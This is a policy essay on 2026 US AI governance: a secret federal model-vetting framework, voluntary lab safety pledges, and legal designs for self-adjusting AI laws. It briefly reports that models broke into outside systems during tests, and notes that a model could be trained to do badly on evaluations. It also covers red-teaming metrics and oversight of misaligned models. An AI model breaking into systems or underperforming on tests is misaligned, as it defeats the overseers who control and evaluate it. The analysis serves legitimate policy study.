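The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt cheaper models that anyone can download. Such an exemption would help small developers, but it is risky if those models become capable enough. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because it ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can recall a model that people have already copied, so a check before release matters most for downloadable models.

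*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly," according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the White House's cyber office refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement.

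In his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something from them. But officials could keep the tests classified and still publish the rule for deciding which models must take them. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes this. The public rule would be based on computing power or capability, and officials would update it over time. Under the present arrangement, the government could raise or lower its threshold without anyone outside noticing. No change to the framework had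 become public by early December.

The Commerce Department's testing center, the office best placed to give an independent view, has become less independent. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it was asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The new reporting line weakens the separation between assessors and rule-makers that McCray and colleagues found in successful programs.

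### Promises with dates

Separately, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord with the administration on September 29, covering audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls these commitments "morally binding." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

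The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. The technical controls address a different danger from the one in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." During the summer, several companies had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests, which a ban on foreign users would not have prevented.

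The companies will choose their own auditors and write their own minimum standards. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that misses a date breaks no law, although after June it has reason to fear another letter from the Commerce Department.

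## Proposals for AI laws that adjust themselves, and what the law allows

In June 2026 the Commerce Department changed the rules for two AI models overnight and never published a standard that other developers could follow. Several scholars instead want legislatures to write future rule changes into statutes now, along with the measurement that would trigger each change, so that developers could read a rule years before it applied to them.

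### Laws with branches

The broadest proposal is *Adaptive AI Laws*, by Skladany, a law professor at Penn State. Borrowing the decision tree from machine learning, Skladany proposes that a legislature pass a set of rules for each future it can foresee. If AI destroys jobs, the law would bring in extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If AI creates jobs, the law would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Skladany adds sliding scales, such as a tax on the wealthy that rises automatically with income inequality, and triggers that take full effect at once. For example, once models passed a set benchmark, the law could ban developers from training them on material about human weaknesses, such as the tendency to follow a crowd.

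Laws that adjust themselves could make agreement easier, because legislators who disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs may still agree on what to do if it does. Companies would also know beforehand what each advance would cost them. Skladany thinks the companies' own capability triggers can't serve this purpose, since they don't bind every developer and carry no penalties.

The proposal contains no numerical thresholds, though, and choosing them is the hard part. FT Chinese's *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty* notes that American states already have trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control. But the trigger for the abortion laws was a Supreme Court ruling, which was easy to identify. A law triggered by rising job losses has to define how many losses are enough and what baseline to measure them against.

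An existing federal program that pays extra weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising shows why that definition matters. Under its main trigger, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must be at least 5 percent, and at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks of the previous two years. Suppose that share jumps from 4 to 8 percent and stays there. It is 200 percent of the earlier average in the first year and 133 percent in the second. By the third year it is only 100 percent, so the extra benefits stop even though as many people are out of work as before. Congress addressed this problem in December 2010 by letting states look back three years. If AI eliminates jobs permanently, a trigger like this would end the extra benefits just as people were finding out that the jobs weren't coming back.

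Another difficulty is that a rule restricting AI because of its effects needs evidence that AI caused them. Unemployment benefits, by contrast, can start without anyone knowing why people lost their jobs. Skladany would limit children's access to AI if it turned out to harm their education as social media has. But researchers took years to establish the harms of social media, and a trigger can't take effect until the research it relies on is done.

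### Waiting until compliance is cheap

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an "automatability trigger," which brings a law into effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. One of them generally favors regulating AI and the other generally doesn't, but they agree on the trigger because both expect AI to do more and more of the work of compliance, such as testing models and writing reports. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait, and opponents would commit to accepting it later.

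Their example is a bill that would penalize the unauthorized export of certain models' weights. It would cover a model that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that could raise a novice's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent, compared with using the internet. At present, experts have to test for this largely by hand, which a small company may be unable to afford. The bill would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test existed that could:

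- tell whether the law covered a model, with at most 1 percent false positives and 1 percent false negatives;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every company on fair terms;
- produce a summary that people could easily check.

The error rates sound strict but would be hard to use. If officials tested 1,000 models and ten were dangerous, a test that just met the standard would wrongly flag about ten harmless ones, so about half of the flagged models would be harmless. The limit on false negatives is a bigger problem because testers would have to prove that a test meets it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, they would need to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss. It is unlikely that anyone has that many, and nobody should build them. The law might never take effect unless the secretary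 accepted weaker evidence.

The secretary could also do nothing. Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of the argument, acknowledges that the proposed clause doesn't force the secretary to make a finding, so an administration hostile to regulation could delay the law for years. A drafter could reverse the default, as the ozone treaty did, and have the law take effect on a fixed date unless the secretary found that no adequate test existed.

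The main objection is that the trigger keeps developers' compliance costs below a ceiling, however great the danger to the public becomes. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities might arrive before compliance becomes cheap. They reply in the shorter article that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. That is less reassuring for pathogens, since a specialized biology model could be dangerous without being able to automate compliance. They also point out that a malicious developer could use an automatic test for dangerous models as a training signal for building one. An automatability trigger seems better suited to reporting duties, where a delay does less harm.

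### A buffer borrowed from banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators agreed in the Basel III rules that banks should hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Regulators use the credit gap as a guide, which is how far the ratio of credit to national income has risen above its long-term trend. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. At a gap of 6 points, the suggested buffer is 1.25 percent. National regulators set the actual buffer and can release it in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

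Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, wants a similar system for the models that AI companies use internally, beginning with a voluntary pilot. The buffers would consist of safeguards instead of capital, such as more testing, tighter network isolation and slower deployment. They would depend on three scores for each model:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
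- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who are less independent or have less access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The best estimates are 0.70 for its autonomy and 0.15 for its reach, but because the company hasn't disclosed everything, the calculation uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. Withholding information therefore raises the model's score. On the best estimates, the model would score about 3.2 × 10^25 and stay out of the strictest tier.

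| Score | Calculation | Result | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-Risk | 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| Red-team hours | 360 internal + 196 contractor + 32 government | 588 | Needs 1,000 |
| Robustness | Share of consistent safe behavior on standard tests | 0.62 | Needs 0.75 |

The testers worked 1,680 hours, but the company's own team did 1,200 of them, and each of those counts as only 0.3 of an hour. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, that team would have to work about 1,370 more, while a fully independent team with complete access would need only 412. Until outsiders had evaluated the model, it could no longer write to the company's production software, and the company couldn't give it more users or tools.

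These scores cover one model at a time. To detect a surge across the industry, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index with three inputs: how fast the leading labs' combined Compute-at-Risk is growing, whether models have crossed danger thresholds declared in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. A public coordinator would have to respond openly to the index but could decide not to follow it.

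Mehta gives no formula for the index and no level at which buffers would rise, so this example uses its own assumptions. Suppose three labs each have a model with the maximum autonomy score of 1 and a Compute-at-Risk of 10^26. The total is 3 × 10^26 and has been growing by 20 percent a quarter. This quarter all three labs use 50 percent more compute, raising the total to 4.5 × 10^26, and two of their models cross a declared threshold for cyberattacks. The coordinator might then raise the testing requirement for the strictest tier from 1,000 weighted hours to 1,500. If growth later fell back to 20 percent, the requirement could return to 1,000.

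The index has a flaw that this example hides. Mehta measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry and regards this moving scale as an advantage. Suppose that compute stays the same but one lab's model becomes twice as autonomous. Its score is already 1 and can't rise, while the other two models' scores fall to 0.5. The combined total drops by a third during a surge, from 3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26. The other two inputs might still show the surge, and the coordinator could rescore past quarters on the new scale, but a fixed scale like OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology would avoid the problem.

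### Should the rules loosen too?

Mehta wants buffers to relax in calmer periods, partly because rules that sometimes loosen may be more likely to survive a change of government. But the index measures how fast AI is advancing, not how capable it has become. If progress stopped for a year after models had become very capable, the index would fall to its lowest point while the models remained just as dangerous. Mehta's system would still require some safeguards based on each model's own scores, so it wouldn't leave the public unprotected. However, banks release their buffers so they can use the capital, and relaxing a safety test frees up no comparable reserve.

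Banking also shows how much depends on the regulator. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero when the pandemic arrived in March 2020 and had raised it to 2 percent by July 2023. The Federal Reserve adopted its own buffer in 2016 and kept it at zero for the next nine years.

Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, prefer one-way rules. They want Congress to use automatic triggers and to set minimum standards that agencies can raise but not lower, in case industry captures an agency or the agency stops acting. This protects the public better than Mehta's two-way buffers if the main danger is a weak regulator. It works less well if the original standard is mistaken, since only Congress could relax it. Drafters also have to check which direction protects the public. For example, the FRONTIER Act's one-way compute threshold can only shrink the law's coverage.

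Gould and Van Loo also describe a trigger that does not depend on measuring AI. A federal requirement would take effect once a given number of states had adopted it. Three states already have frontier safety laws, so if the threshold were ten, seven more could bring a national rule into effect without another vote in Congress. Gould and Van Loo warn that Congress would have to design such a trigger carefully for it to survive a constitutional challenge.

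### Laws that wait for a finding

The challenge would rest on the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress can't give its lawmaking power to anyone else. The Supreme Court has long allowed laws that depend on a later finding of fact. The tariff law in *Field v. Clark* (1892) let sugar, coffee and some other goods in duty-free. But it required the president to suspend that treatment for any country whose own duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable." Congress had already set the duties that would then apply. The Court held that the president was only deciding whether the event Congress had described had happened, not making law.

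In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court went further and upheld a 1922 law that let the president raise or lower a tariff by up to half, to equalize the costs of producing an article in the United States and in the main competing country. An importer who had to pay six cents a pound on barium dioxide instead of four argued that only Congress could change the rate. Chief Justice Taft, who had written the car-search opinion three years earlier, wrote that the law was valid because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

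The 1922 tariff law was closer to equilibrium adjustment than most AI proposals are. It specified the balance to keep, how to measure change, who would adjust the rate and the largest adjustment allowed. It also required officials to compare conditions at home and abroad, as the SCALE Act's rolling limit on chip exports would. But presidents in the 1920s used the power mostly to raise tariffs. Even when a formula allows changes in both directions, the adjustments may mostly favor whoever presses hardest for them.

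The Court last struck down federal laws for lacking an intelligible principle in 1935, the only year it has done so. Opponents of federal agencies hoped to revive the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission sets their contribution rate every quarter. The rate rose from about 6 percent of the relevant revenue in 2000 to about 36 percent in 2025, and Congress had set no maximum. The justices upheld the system six to three. Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had limited the commission by telling it to raise what was "sufficient" for defined purposes, and therefore no more than that.

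Two details of that case matter for AI. The 1996 law defines the service that the fund supports as "an evolving level of telecommunications services," which the commission must update as technology advances. The Court accepted a rule whose content changes with technology, as long as Congress says what the changes are for. The commission also relies on a private company to project how much money the fund will need, which the Court allowed because the commission makes the final decision. An AI law could probably use a private tester's scores if an agency made the final decision, but a law that changed automatically with those scores would be legally riskier.

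On this reasoning, O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger looks safe, since the secretary would be checking for conditions that Congress had listed. Skladany's sliding scales would be safer still if they moved automatically with a published statistic. Mehta's coordinator, who could depart from the index, would need a statute specifying the buffers' purpose. The state trigger is harder to defend as a finding of fact, because state legislatures would be choosing whether a federal duty came into force. Three justices, led by Gorsuch, dissented in 2025 in favor of a stricter test, so a drafter shouldn't rely on the current one lasting. These cases limit only Congress; state courts apply their own constitutions to state legislatures, and some are stricter.

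### Old statutes, new readings

An agency that has no express power to update a rule may try to get the same result by reinterpreting an old law. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court let the EPA adopt a new reading of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act, which allowed some owners to modify old plants without triggering the controls for new ones. For the next forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if the agency had changed its mind.

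*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they treat its meaning as fixed at the time Congress passed it. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new. An agency that reinterprets an old statute to deal with AI therefore starts at a disadvantage. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, for example, went against the department's own published opinions on remote use of software. It is uncertain how far *Loper Bright* applies to that letter, because the ruling rests on an administrative procedure law from which Congress exempted export decisions.

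The ruling has much less effect on statutes that provide for their own updating. The Court recognized that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term, and that judges then check only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A law requiring an agency to revise a compute threshold every year would fit this description. But agencies had used reinterpretation much as Kerr's judges do, to restore a balance that nobody had planned to adjust. Congress now has to foresee the need for adjustment when it writes the law.

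The statute also has to be specific. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied to the EPA's climate rules in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Gould and Van Loo would ideally give agencies open-ended powers to deal with unforeseen dangers, but they recommend precision because courts may read a broad grant of power narrowly or strike it down. The safest statute would probably state its purpose and procedure exactly and let the agency set only the number. That approach suits a compute threshold better than it suits unforeseen dangers.

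### What the Commission can't change

EU law sets a different limit. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament and the Council can let the Commission change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules that gave border guards powers to stop and search ships. It held that an element is essential if it requires political choices that weigh conflicting interests, and that the EU's legislature must make those choices itself.

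The Commission can clearly change the AI Act's figure of 10^25, because the Act names that figure and says the thresholds should reflect the state of the art. It couldn't use the same power to replace the Act's focus on high-impact models with a trigger based on unemployment. The choice of baseline falls between these cases. Raising the threshold as the leading models grow fits the Act's wording. Lowering it to keep covering a fixed level of danger would be easier to challenge, because that involves weighing the public's protection from older abilities against the burden on companies that have caught up with them. Parliament and the Council could settle this by writing the baseline into the Act.

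The Commission's power to adjust the threshold lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under an American sunset clause, the power would end if nobody acted.

### The case against chasing technology

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks the whole effort is a mistake. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to the elevator and ChatGPT, in which people greet a new technology with wonder, grow afraid of it, and then pass laws that outlast the fear. He argues that legislators can't gather enough knowledge to regulate a changing technology well, so they codify answers "before the questions have even stabilized." General laws on fraud, injury, contracts and crime already apply to new inventions, and judges can extend them case by case. He concludes that "the law must not chase" technology, however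 fast it moves. An article in Lawfare makes a similar argument but allows for some new laws if legislators limit how long they last.

Dickinson cites Kerr's work on computer trespass as an example of his general approach, and both prefer to let the law develop after the facts are clear. Dickinson accepts changes that are "rare, modest, and general." His point about knowledge raises a serious problem for Skladany's decision trees, which require legislators to choose the right response to events they have never seen. Even if a trigger can remove the need to predict when an event will happen, legislators must still predict which response will help.

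The argument is weaker where harm is sudden and irreversible. Courts usually act after someone has been injured, and damages could not undo an engineered epidemic. Case-by-case law is also slow, as the seven years before the phone-location ruling show. In his account of "ossification," Dickinson argues that agencies avoid updating their rules because the procedures have become so burdensome. That is a good reason not to give an agency a rigid rule, but it also supports letting a rule change by formula, or by a short procedure like the ozone treaty's adjustments.

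### Who controls the measure?

Dickinson also expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and to gain from rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He cites Mississippi's age-verification law, after which the small social network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. A self-adjusting law might make regulatory capture worse, because a company that influenced the measure once would benefit every time the rule moved. In 2002, for example, exporters supplied the forecast that justified a large increase in the supercomputer limits.

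Large banks may use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, and some also manipulated their measures by choosing assumptions that made the risk look small. The Basel regulators responded with a floor, so the figure a bank uses for its risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of the standard method's. If the standard method produces $100 billion and the bank's model produces $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Mehta wants standard tables to provide a similar floor for AI scores, with companies publishing both figures and outsiders auditing them. This would limit how much a company could gain from favorable assumptions about its own models, but not what the industry could gain by influencing the tables.

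Mehta also worries that the government could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those it disliked. He recommends court review, legal limits on how officials use the reports, and sunset clauses that require the coordinator to seek renewal. After the events of June, these protections seem as necessary as the ones against capture.

### Institutions before indexes

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, don't discuss self-adjusting laws, but their argument casts doubt on indexing rules to capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine when the effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Standard tests mostly use checkable answers, so an index built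 from them could rise sharply while AI's effect on most workplaces barely changed.

That is a good reason to base Skladany's job and education rules on effects instead of test scores, but it only weakly supports waiting for effects where one person with a capable model could do great harm, because that person doesn't need schools or employers to adopt the technology first. A legislature could use capability triggers for weapons and cyberattacks, and slower economic measures for taxes and benefits.

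Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of existing institutions, along with defenses that help society withstand harm when safeguards fail. Bommasani also helped write the California report that urged lawmakers to make their thresholds easy to revise, so support for institutional reform is compatible with support for flexible rules. Each of the more detailed proposals depends on an institution. O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal needs a commerce secretary who is willing to make a finding. Mehta suggests the Commerce Department's testing center as the technical evaluator, but the center can't require companies to report to it.
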